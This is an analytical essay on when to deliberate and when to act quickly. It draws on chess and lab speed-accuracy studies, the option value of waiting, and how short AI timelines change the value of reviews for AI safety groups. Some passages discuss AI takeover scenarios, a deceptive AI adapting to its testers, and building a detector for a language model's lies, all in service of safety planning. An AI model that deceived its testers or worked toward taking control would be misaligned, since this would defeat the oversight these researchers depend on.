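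They compared each move with the one that the chess program Stockfish ranked best after searching 24 moves ahead. Stockfish's estimated rating was about 3,544, while the world champion Magnus Carlsen's was 2,856. Its moves are better on average than any human's, though not necessarily perfect. The players spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each move and chose Stockfish's move 56.5% of the time.

Each extra minute a player spent on a move was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point lower chance of choosing the best move. This estimate comes from comparing moves by the same player in the same game, so differences between strong and weak players can't explain it. When Sunde and colleagues also accounted for the time left on the clock, the complexity of the position and the gap between the best and second-best moves, the figure fell to 1.6 points.

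Chess players, like the doctors with their written cases, tend to take longer over problems they find hard. *Complex decisions*, AlphaGalileo's press release about a later version of the study, also mentions that decision time reflects how difficult a problem seems, though its subtitle, "The faster the better", is easy to read as advice to hurry.

A made-up example shows how misleading the pattern could be. In easy positions, a player takes one minute and finds the best move 80% of the time. In hard ones, the player would find it 30% of the time after one minute and 40% after five, so the player takes five. In the records, fast moves would succeed 80% of the time and slow ones 40%. Extra time would appear to do harm, but hurrying the hard moves would cut their success rate to 30%.

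The controls for difficulty help only partly, because Sunde and colleagues measured complexity by how many positions Stockfish had to examine, and what is hard for a computer may be easy for a grandmaster. Their results for complex positions also depend on how move quality is measured. Extra time went with an even lower chance of playing the best move in complex positions, but this pattern reversed when they measured how much worse a move was than the best one. The results therefore don't clearly show that thinking is least useful in complex positions.

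The same data contain a hint that time is useful. Among moves that took equally long and were about equally difficult, players with more time left on the clock did slightly better. Sunde and colleagues also cite earlier research in which more time to deliberate improved chess players' performance.

People should be more accurate with more time if an experimenter decides when they must answer, because they have more information. But when people decide for themselves, the slow answers mostly come from hard problems and unclear evidence. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, this selection outweighs the benefit of extra information, so average accuracy falls with time as long as people start with realistic beliefs. An earlier draft, *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015), cites laboratory evidence that slower answers were worse under normal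 conditions but better when people had an incentive to be quick.

Comparing different people can give yet another result. On tests designed to catch people who accept the first answer that comes to mind, faster respondents are less likely to be right. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that impulsive people behave as if delay were more harmful, so they settle for less evidence. A manager whose fastest decisions are usually her best could still be deciding too fast.

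Response time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (2024) warns against relying on it alone. People may answer at once because the question is easy and they know the answer, or because it is very hard and they have given up.

### Do people stop at the right time?

Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, tested this question at Princeton with visual puzzles. In one experiment, 20 people judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. In another, 60 people judged whether stars filled more or less than half of a grid. Participants earned one cent for each right answer, and the highest earner in each group of 20 won $100. Each session lasted a fixed number of minutes, so spending longer on one puzzle left less time for the others.

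To earn the most money, a participant had to maximise the reward rate:

reward rate = (1 − error rate) / (decision time + T₀ + D + error rate × Dₚ)

T₀ is the time needed to see the puzzle and press a key, D is the wait before the next puzzle, and Dₚ is an extra wait after a mistake. A longer wait between puzzles should make people more careful, because they get fewer chances to earn. The participants did become slower and more accurate as the wait increased.

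On average, though, they were more careful than was best for their earnings. The 30% who earned the most came close to the ideal, while some of the lowest earners took about ten times as long as the others. One participant, who sometimes counted the stars row by row, took up to nine seconds to answer.

The model also implies, oddly, that people should spend the longest on puzzles they get wrong about 18% of the time. When a puzzle is nearly hopeless, they would earn more by guessing immediately and moving on. Bogacz and colleagues suspect that people feel uncomfortable answering at random.

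The participants may have cared about being right for its own sake. Their caution could also have been sensible if they didn't know the best threshold, because in this model setting it too high does less harm than setting it too low. If A and c are both 1 and there are two seconds between one decision and the start of the next, the best threshold is about 0.65. Setting it 50% too low reduces earnings by 5.6%, while setting it 50% too high reduces them by 3.4%. *Of monkeys and men*, a review of this research, notes that the people who favoured accuracy may not have been fully familiar with the task.

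We shouldn't take this as a general excuse for excessive care, because delay didn't make the dots more dangerous, whereas it would have made an outbreak more dangerous.

People also have to divide their time between choices. In *The allocation of time in decision-making*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009) gave people 27 choices between payments at different dates. A model in which people spend less time on a choice when one option is clearly better, explained 54% of the variation in average decision time. So people adjust their thinking time to the problem, roughly in the right direction.

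In experiments published in 2016, people spent too long choosing between options of nearly equal value, even when they could have earned more by using that time for choices where the options differed greatly. When the experimenters cut them off for taking too long on a decision, they used their time better. Someone who spends 50 minutes of an hour comparing two similar printers has only ten left to choose an office, so a time limit on the printers would help even if it sometimes led to the worse printer.

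A time limit works here because the slow decisions were mostly unimportant. The same limit could do serious harm if a decision is slow because the options are very different and the evidence is hard to get. Sometimes people benefit from being made to wait. *Pause before action* argues from simulations and an experiment that a short compulsory pause can improve decisions more than a long one, since the drawbacks of thinking grow the longer it goes on.

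### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

So far the group could study for longer but could not reverse its choice. An irreversible choice also gives up the option of choosing later with better information. This is the central idea of *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), in which the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argue that a firm shouldn't make an irreversible investment just because the expected return exceeds the cost. The return also has to make up for the lost option to wait.

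For example, a company can buy a machine for £100,000 now or in a year, and can't resell it. The machine will bring in £180,000 if the company's main customer renews a contract and £60,000 if the customer leaves. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the company will know which in a year.

- If it buys now, its expected profit is 0.5 × £180,000 + 0.5 × £60,000 − £100,000 = £20,000.
- If it waits, it buys only if the customer renews, so its expected profit is 0.5 × (£180,000 − £100,000) = £40,000, less whatever the year's delay costs.

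Buying now is profitable on average, but waiting is better if the delay costs less than £20,000. That figure is the value of a 50% chance of avoiding a £40,000 loss. If the good outcome were £300,000 instead of £180,000, both expected profits would rise by £60,000 and the difference between them would be the same. The delay would probably cost more, though, since the company would be postponing a larger return.

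The higher the machine's resale price, the closer the purchase is to what Bezos calls a two-way door. If the company could resell it for £80,000, buying now would bring an expected profit of £30,000, and waiting would bring only £10,000 more, before subtracting the cost of delay. With a full refund, waiting would have no advantage.

The case for waiting depends on learning something useful in the meantime. If the customer won't decide for three years, a company that waits one year loses money and learns nothing. The news must also be able to change the decision. If the machine would bring in £110,000 even without the customer, the company should buy it either way, so it gains nothing by waiting. Sometimes the only way to learn is to act. A company that wants to know whether it can run the machine properly might rent one for a month, which commits it to very little.

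The option to buy may also disappear. If there is a 50% chance that a competitor will buy the last machine during the year, the expected profit from waiting falls to £20,000, the same as from buying now. Any cost of delay makes waiting the worse choice. "It's irreversible, so we should wait" is therefore an incomplete argument. Whoever makes it should be able to say what they expect to learn, when they will learn it and which result would change their mind.

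### What the models leave out

These models start with a fixed list of options, but in practice a better option may be one nobody has thought of yet. In the earlier example, the two projects are worth 100 and 60, and a week's delay costs 7. Studying them for a week adds only 6, so the group should choose at once. But if a week spent looking for other projects had a 20% chance of finding one worth 150, it would add 20% of 70, or 14, and be well worth the delay. Nobody can calculate that 20% from evidence about the first two projects. A group can at least notice whether it is comparing familiar options or looking for new ones, since the search may still be worth the delay when further comparison no longer is.

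The group also has to guess what delay costs, which can undermine the whole method. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that if the cost of time can vary in any way, almost any pattern of stopping is the best policy for some set of costs, so members can justify either continuing or stopping by assuming the right costs. The group therefore needs an estimate that doesn't depend on which of these its members prefer, such as one from the people waiting for the decision.

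A rough estimate is often good enough. If the group knows only that a week costs between 1 and 7, it could study the two original projects for two weeks. Two weeks is the best choice if a week costs 3. The result is 2 short of the best possible if a week costs 1, and 4 short if a week costs 7. Studying for four weeks could leave the group 14 short.

Estimates of how much more study will help are just as uncertain. The 65%, 75%, 81% and 85% in the first table are invented, and a real group wouldn't have such figures. If it has made many similar choices, it can look at how often it changed its mind in the second or third week of study. For a new kind of choice, it has to rely on judgment.

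Working out when to stop deliberating also takes time, as does working out how long to spend on that, and so on without end. The earlier numbers give a rough idea of where to stop. A group that would otherwise study for two weeks can gain at most 4 by learning the exact cost of delay. If a week of delay costs 7, taking four working days to find that out would cost more than the group could gain.

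For small, frequent decisions, it makes more sense to set one rule for how long to deliberate than to calculate it each time. Fudenberg and colleagues cite work by Vul and others (2014) on people who can use the time they save to make more decisions. Under a range of conditions, their best strategy is to choose after a single sample of evidence. A group could set a rule of spending ten minutes on any purchase under £500, and reconsider it at the end of the year if the purchases have gone badly.

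## What short AI timelines do to the value of deliberation

The shorter the ten-person research group's timelines are, the more its two-week review has to improve the remaining work to be worth the delay. The required improvement is modest if the group has a year left, but large if it has only three months.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Most of the recent argument about timelines concerns one investigation by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team studied internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current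 acceleration to AI.

The estimate is very uncertain. METR's range runs from about 1.3 to three times the old pace, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Lorica adds that the figure falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main reasons for METR's conclusions.

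Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than a doubling of researchers' speed. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation. A model's capabilities depend on its algorithms and on the computing power used to train it. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Improving them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra guesses that the true figure is now about ten, because the easy ideas run out sooner, and Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12. If the acceleration keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

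The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term means AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

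Even the most aggressive version of their own model gave less than a 4% chance to the speedup they now infer from METR's report. One of their new forecasts keeps this model and discards the runs that don't match METR's estimate, so it depends on the model being right about a situation to which it gave a very low probability. Their simpler extrapolations, which don't rely on the full model, mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

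Some sceptics accept the acceleration but doubt that it leads so quickly to superintelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often expect the step from there to superintelligence to be slow, because AI would need data from fields where data is hard to collect. METR's findings don't bear on that step.

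Tadepalli also questions how much of the acceleration AI has caused. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which

software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour and C is the computing power available for experiments. To double progress with C fixed, L has to rise about 3.5 times. If C doubles too, L only has to double. Anthropic had a good reason to buy more experimental compute as its researchers sped up, and Tadepalli estimates that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. This matters because the frightening forecasts depend on AI speeding up its own improvement, and a company can't keep doubling its computing budget so easily.

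Forecasters often extrapolate the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects to the benchmarks used to estimate that length. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) finds METR's report strong evidence, if taken at face value, that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, since a shortage of computing power could still slow it. This seems about right. A group can reasonably plan for a substantial chance that it has only a year or so left, but it would be a mistake to treat that as certain.

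### A clock that moves

Three times in two years, Nikola Jurkovic has published a median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the date by which Jurkovic thinks AGI is 50% likely to have arrived. Jurkovic defines AGI as a system that could do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. The first median appeared in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2024), and the other two are in notes Jurkovic added at the top of that essay.

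| Date of the forecast | Median date for AGI | Time left | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | End of 2027 | 3 years | |
| February 2026 | End of 2029 | 3.9 years | AI progressed a little less in 2025 than Jurkovic had predicted, with smaller effects |
| November 2026 | About the end of 2027 | 1.1 years | METR's report on Anthropic |

In the nine months between the second and third forecasts, the estimated time left fell by 33 months. Someone who started a three-year project based on the February forecast would have had good reason to reconsider it by November, with most of the work still to do.

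Jurkovic also works at METR and contributed to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). This doesn't make the forecast wrong, but Cotra, Jurkovic and the AI Futures Project all relied heavily on the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached similar dates independently.

The AI Futures Project has also changed its forecasts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change and that the forecasters felt "somewhat more confident", but they made their large revision less than three months later.

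If people keep moving the date, they can stay in a hurry indefinitely. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) compares this to a Shepard tone, a sound that loops but seems to rise in pitch forever. It proposes a stopping rule, set in advance, under which people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically as it did in mid-2025. The condition is vague, as Valentine admits, and AI has already changed so much since mid-2025 that it probably won't be met. But a group could write a more precise one, such as "if AI isn't doing most of the research at any leading company by the end of 2028, we'll go back to planning five years ahead".

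### How much a review has to improve the work

Suppose the group has T weeks left, all worth the same, and a review stops all work for d of them. If the review makes each remaining week more valuable by a fraction g, it is worth holding when

(T − d)(1 + g) > T

which rearranges to

g > d / (T − d)

The table shows the smallest improvement that justifies the review, with 52 weeks to the year.

| Time left | One-week review | Two-week review | Four-week review | Eight-week review |
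|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 0.6% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 5.4% |
| One year | 2.0% | 4.0% | 8.3% | 18% |
| Six months | 4.0% | 8.3% | 18% | 44% |
| Three months | 8.3% | 18% | 44% | 160% |

If the time left falls from three years to one, the improvement that a two-week review must produce to justify the delay triples, but only to 4%. With three months left, however, an eight-week review would have to make the remaining five weeks 2.6 times as valuable.

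The improvement needed to justify a review depends only on the share of the remaining time it takes. If the group's timelines fall from a year to six months, it can cut the review from two weeks to one and still need an improvement of 4%. It may not lose much, because the first week of a review usually finds most of what a longer one would. On Jurkovic's three forecasts, a two-week review would have needed an improvement of 1.3%, then 1.0%, then 3.5%. Although the forecast date moved by years, a group that expected a gain of 10% should have held the review every time.

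### When the simple formula is wrong

If only a share s of the group's members hold the review while the others keep working, the required improvement falls to s × d / (T − d). If three of the ten members review for two weeks, it is 1.2% with a year left and 2.5% with six months left. The other seven may spend those weeks on work that the review then cancels, but they would have lost the same time if they had stopped. The three reviewers may miss something the others know, so they should first collect everyone's written opinions.

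A fixed deadline can make even a good review a mistake. If politicians vote in 12 weeks and a group needs 11 to prepare its evidence, it has only one week to spare for a review. With a two-week review, the evidence would arrive too late to affect the vote, however much the review improved it.

When nobody knows the date, the loss is more gradual. Suppose the group is building a tool that will help only if it is ready before AI takes over most AI research. The group has a 60% chance of finishing in time, and each week of delay lowers this by one percentage point. A two-week review cuts the chance to 58%, so the review has to make the tool about 3.4% more useful to make up for the delay.

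The formula also treats all weeks as equally valuable. If AI tools keep making researchers more productive, a review done now uses up the group's least productive weeks. With a year left and output per week doubling every six months, a two-week review breaks even with an improvement of only 1.9%. But if the work loses its value quickly, perhaps because governments are making the important decisions now, the early weeks matter most. If the value of a week's work halves every six months, the same review breaks even with an improvement of 7.4%.

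A group that is unsure how long it has should weigh all its estimates, not just use the shortest. If it thinks six months and three years are equally likely, it has 91 weeks left on average, and a two-week review must improve the remaining work by about 2.2% to make up for the lost time. That is much closer to the three-year figure than to the six-month one, because most of the weeks the review could improve are in the longer scenario. If a week of work does five times as much good in the short scenario as in the long one, the required improvement rises to 4.4%.

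All these changes matter much less than the possibility that the plan is aimed at the wrong thing. Suppose the plan has a 10% chance of being worthless, and the review has a 50% chance of noticing this and finding a good replacement. The review then raises the expected value of each remaining week from 90% to 95% of a good plan's value, a 5.6% improvement. This justifies a two-week review with a year left, but not with six months left. If the chance that the plan is worthless is 30%, the improvement is 21%, and the review is worthwhile if the group has more than about 11 weeks left.

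Shorter timelines make this kind of mistake more likely. A group that expected ten years may have planned to train students who would be useful in five. When its timelines fall to one year, a review takes a bigger share of the remaining time, but the old plan is also much more likely to be wrong, so the weeks after a report like METR's are a bad time to skip a review. Jurkovic's 2024 essay makes the related point that people who planned for ten or twenty years should probably change or accelerate their plans.

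### Whether to drop slow projects

*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) advises nontechnical people to lobby the labs or California for a pause instead of working on slower plans. Lobbying the federal government is a third option, but only if the next six months bring a major incident about ten times as severe as the one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Jurkovic recommends that technical people outside the companies measure AI progress and gather evidence of danger, which a pause would depend on. Some people should still work on making the first automated researchers safe, in case no pause happens.

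The argument depends on how likely a slow project is to finish too late. Suppose a slow project takes three years and, if it finishes in time, is worth k times as much as a fast project that takes six months. If p is the chance that the slow one finishes too late, and the fast one always finishes in time, the slow project is better when

k × (1 − p) > 1

Someone with Jurkovic's February forecast might have put p at 40%, so the slow project had to be worth 1.7 times as much as the fast one. With the November forecast, p might be 80%, and the slow project has to be worth five times as much. Many slow projects could be worth choosing under the February forecast but not under the November one.

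But speed alone doesn't make a project valuable. An expert on international treaties may have almost no influence on the California legislature, and if learning the new job takes eight weeks, 31% of a six-month period is gone. Jurkovic's case is strongest for people who already know the companies or the legislators, because everyone else would be giving up work they do well for work they may do badly. Even someone who accepts the forecast should spend a few days comparing the options, since choosing the wrong one could waste months.

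Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. He argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that or has no fallback in case 2027 passes uneventfully. This test is sensible for the field as a whole but harsh for a single project, because one group can work on a law for next spring while another trains researchers for 2032, and neither has to cover both cases.

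Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, questioned the focus on short timelines before METR's report came out. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Leverage here means how much good a given effort would do if a scenario came true, regardless of how likely it is.

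People usually argue that effort matters most if AI timelines are short, because the danger is greater and fewer people would be working on it. Forethought accepts both points, but adds that longer timelines would give people time to gather resources and understand the problem better. The effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large after eight years.

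To value a reduction in the risk of an AI takeover, Forethought also multiplies it by how good the future would be without a takeover. It estimates that this future would be 30 to 50% better if automation came by 2035 than if it came by 2027, partly because a slower transition makes it less likely that a few people seize power. Somebody who could lower the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore have to lower it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers can plausibly achieve this larger reduction, but funders usually can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year.

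Forethought's note concludes that work against AI takeover matters most if there are two to ten years left, with direct work at the shorter end and funding at the longer end. Work on making the future better in other ways matters most if there are more than ten years left. Forethought calls the note rough, and its 30 to 50% figure rests on guesses, such as how much of the future authoritarian governments would control.

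People still have to multiply leverage by probability, and the probabilities have changed. Suppose a funder's money does 1.5 times as much good in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one. If the funder thought in January that the 2027 scenario had a 15% chance and the 2035 scenario 45%, the 2035 scenario deserved 4.5 times the weight. If the chances are now 50% and 30%, the 2027 scenario deserves slightly more. Forethought's argument can therefore still hold after METR's report, even if many people who accept it should now act differently.

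### What to give up in an emergency

People who think they have a year left often consider working longer hours and dropping everything else. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, argued in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022) that what to sacrifice depends partly on the time-scale. Skipping sleep may help somebody who has five hours to solve a problem, but it will probably hurt somebody who has a year.

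The other is how well people know what to do. If you will lose your home unless you pay the mortgage, you know you need money, and it may be worth working long hours at an exhausting job. If you don't know how to solve the problem, you should mostly protect what is useful in general, such as your health, friendships and capacity to notice new things, because you can't tell which of them you will need. Salamon thought that people in AI safety had a poor understanding of their problem, and relied on this more than on any view about timelines.

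The break-even formula shows where this advice stops working. Suppose ten weeks studying a new field would make a researcher 15% more productive. With three years left, the study has to raise productivity by 6.8% to break even, so it is worthwhile. With one year left, it has to raise productivity by 24%, so it isn't, however little the researcher knows about the field. Time spent improving general abilities, like time spent on a review, has to bring enough benefit before the end to make up for the work it displaces. Sleep easily does this because its benefits come the next day.

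Salamon and Jurkovic hardly disagree about daily habits. Jurkovic's 2024 essay advises readers to "speedrun everything", meaning skip preparatory steps and try the important work at once, but it also tells them not to neglect their health. In a later comment on the essay, written when the median had moved to the end of 2029, Jurkovic still endorsed the recommendations. Their deeper disagreement is about strategy. Jurkovic names the goal, the institutions to lobby and the months in which to do it, while Salamon would ask how anyone knows that this will work. An unconvincing answer would be a reason to deliberate even with very little time left.

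Elias Schmied makes a different case in *A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026): other things being equal, people in AI safety should try less hard. He reasons that they can't be sure their work does more good than harm, so they need good judgment to avoid harm. Trying very hard distorts that judgment, he argues, because people bend the evidence to justify what they are doing and have less time to question it.

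Schmied lists several ways that safety work could backfire. Bad regulation could make conflict between great powers more likely, activism could turn people against the cause, and research meant to make AI safer could make it more capable. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, who has long funded and worked on AI safety, as saying the odds of doing good are "worse than 51/49".

When work is only slightly more likely to do good than harm, a short delay loses little expected value. Suppose each week of work has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm. A week is then worth 0.02 units on average, so a two-week review loses 0.04. If the review raised the odds to 52/48, each of the other 50 weeks of the year would be worth 0.02 more, for a total gain of one unit, or 25 times the loss. But a two-week review may not improve the odds at all, because two weeks is probably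 too short to settle questions such as whether AI regulation will lead to war.

The claim about distorted judgment also has little evidence. Schmied relies mostly on introspection and a speculative theory of the brain, and admits that arguments for trying harder might outweigh his own. Versity's founders and managers avoided an argument they needed to have, partly because they felt rushed, but they weren't necessarily trying harder than anyone else. A commenter on the essay suggested that the problem is charging in a direction chosen beforehand rather than effort itself, since questioning that direction also takes effort. This version of the argument is better because people can act on it without doing any less.

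### Which advantages of speed carry over

In Boyd's account, the faster side wins by confusing an opponent who reacts. Deciding quickly gives researchers no such advantage over the technical problem of making AI safe, because a flaw in a training method will be just as hard to find next week. A deceptive AI system might react to its testers, which is a reason to vary the tests and keep them secret, but making unrelated decisions faster won't confuse it.

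Rival developers often react to a company's lead in ways that cancel it. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report removed information that could speed up other AI developers. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. A company that hurries to gain a lead may therefore speed up its rivals too, leaving everyone less time to deliberate.

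Häggström's *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who used to lead AI safety work at a US government institute, thinks AI could plausibly take control within six to twelve months, though he stresses how uncertain this is. According to Häggström, he also thinks that theft by foreign governments would make AI development harder to stop. If he is right, a slow decision to pause could do enormous harm. If AI progress is twice as fast as before, a two-week delay allows as much progress as four weeks used to.

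Political opponents react too, and here Boyd's theory fits better. If campaigners introduce a bill before the companies have prepared their objections, they may gain a lasting advantage, because a law stays in force until somebody repeals it. But campaigners often wait months to learn whether a tactic has worked, so if they make several fast moves in a row, they may be guessing each time. Moving fast can also unite their opponents and push neutral groups to join them, a risk that a fighter pilot doesn't face in a dogfight.

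Policy windows, the short periods when politicians are willing to act, are the best reason for some people to hurry. Suppose a serious incident makes Congress willing to regulate AI for about four weeks, and writing a workable bill takes six. Only people who started before the incident could finish in time. Jurkovic warned in a 2024 essay of a moment when politicians would want to lock down the AI companies and might have only poor plans to choose from. The remedy is to do the slow work of deciding what a bill should contain before the window opens, as Boyd's pilots did their slow work in training.

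The startup founders' argument for quick trials applies only where people can survive the errors. Suppose a company quickly releases ten systems, each with a 2% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 18%. If it carefully releases three systems instead, each with a 0.5% chance, the total is 1.5%. The company may learn more from the quick releases, but it would learn from a disaster too late to use the lesson, and most of the people harmed would have had no say in the decision.

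Most of the research group's own mistakes are much smaller. If a three-day experiment fails, the group loses three days and can then run another. With a year left, it should probably run many such experiments with little discussion, and save its two weeks for deciding which question the experiments should answer.

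## Telling useful care from paralysis in AI safety decisions

Decisions in AI safety differ enormously in how much harm a mistake or a delay would do, so a single rule about speed would be wrong for most of them. The table sorts seven common decisions. The times in the last column are rough judgements for a group that thinks it has about a year.

| Decision | Can people undo it? | What delay costs | What deliberation could reveal | Reasonable time |
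|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next experiment | Yes, within days | A small, steady loss | Little that the experiment won't | Minutes, or an hour at most |
| A hire | Partly, with harm to the person hired | A steady loss of work | Skill, from a trial task | Two to four weeks |
| A small grant | No, but the next grant can be better | A steady loss, and applicants who give up | Whether the applicant can do the work | A few hours' work, with an answer in two weeks |
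| A change of research agenda | Partly, after months | A steady loss | Whether anybody needs the answer | One or two weeks |
| A public statement | No | Often everything, after a deadline | False claims and likely misreadings | A day or two |
| Advice to a government | Rarely, once it is law | Everything, if a policy window closes | Loopholes and side effects | Months beforehand, then days |
| The release of a model | No, if anyone can download it | Lost income and sometimes lost protection | Dangerous abilities | Until it passes tests fixed in advance |

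A group that is hiring can fit a structured interview and a paid trial task into a few weeks. If two candidates still look equal after that, the group should pick either one.

A change of research agenda deserves a proper review because much later work depends on it, but a group shouldn't review its agenda every month. If each change takes six weeks of learning, a group that changes its agenda three times in a year loses 18 of its 52 weeks.

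An organisation can delete a public statement, but not the copies other people have made. The worst mistakes are usually quick to find, though. Someone who didn't write the statement can spend an hour looking for false claims and for sentences that an opponent could quote out of context. After that, most of the discussion is about wording. A statement that accuses someone or describes a dangerous technique needs a longer review.

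If a minister wants advice on a new law by Friday, a group that already has a draft can spend the week checking it. A group without one should probably offer only the advice it is sure of, and suggest that the law expire unless legislators renew it, so that mistakes are easier to undo.

### Which experiment comes first

Running a short experiment usually teaches a researcher more than discussing it, but the order of the steps matters. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, used to start projects with the easiest parts. He often found a fundamental obstacle when he reached the hard part, and had to throw the easy work away. His rule is to start with whatever removes the most uncertainty per hour.

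Suppose a researcher wants to build a detector for a language model's lies. Collecting the data will take 15 days and has a 90% chance of working. Checking whether the model lies at all in the chosen setting will take two days, and there is a 60% chance that it does. The project needs both to succeed. If she collects the data first, she has a 10% chance of avoiding the two-day check, an expected saving of 0.2 days. If she starts with the check, she has a 40% chance of avoiding 15 days of data collection, an expected saving of six days.

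With five steps there are 120 possible orders, so Steinhardt also has a shortcut. He treats a failure as equally likely to show up at any moment during a step. If a step takes t days and succeeds with probability p, failures show up at a rate of

−ln(p) / t

per day, and the researcher starts with the step that has the highest rate. The rate is 0.26 for the check and 0.007 for the data. These probabilities are guesses, but the rates differ so much that fairly large errors wouldn't change the order.

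The shortcut can disagree with the first method when two steps are close. For a half-hour step with a 90% chance of success and a four-hour step with a 40% chance, counting the time saved favours the short step, while the shortcut slightly favours the long one. The two differ because the shortcut assumes the researcher may notice a failure partway through the four hours.

It is often even better to look for a quick test of each step before completing any of them. The researcher could collect 50 examples by hand in a morning and check whether they are any good. If they aren't, she should find out why, because a failed attempt may rule out only one way of doing the step.

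Steinhardt made little progress for over a year before he adopted this approach, and afterwards he finished a project about every four months. He had changed other habits too, so we can't tell from his record how much the approach helped. The main argument for it is the arithmetic, which is convincing when the steps depend on one another.

### When AI makes trials and reviews cheap

AI systems can now choose many of these experiments themselves. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each model only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI programmer, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each run could use 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt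 at each problem served as the standard.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score, the model would need about 17. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay.

The limit on computing didn't count the time a model spent thinking, so this finding doesn't show that researchers should choose experiments hastily. In one test, Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep reasoning between experiments when it would otherwise have sat idle. It became about 1.4 times as efficient, but the interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so it may not have improved. With the extra reasoning, the model often made numerical predictions and listed in advance what would make it cancel an experiment. The founders with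 scientific training learned a similar habit.

The models were worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. The experts with the strongest attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. One of the leading models, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment. Repeating experiments matters more as they become easier to run. If an AI system tests 50 useless ideas in a week, and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. A group that can run experiments easily can spend less time debating which to run next, but it should spend more time deciding beforehand what would count as success.

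TasteVal also gave the models a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, though with so few problems this could be chance. Safety research often has no such score. For example, a group can count how many planted lies a detector catches, but it has no easy way to count lies that arise on their own.

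Somebody also has to choose the problem, and TasteVal doesn't measure how well that is done. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) report that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. The pattern may differ between fields. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that models matched human researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

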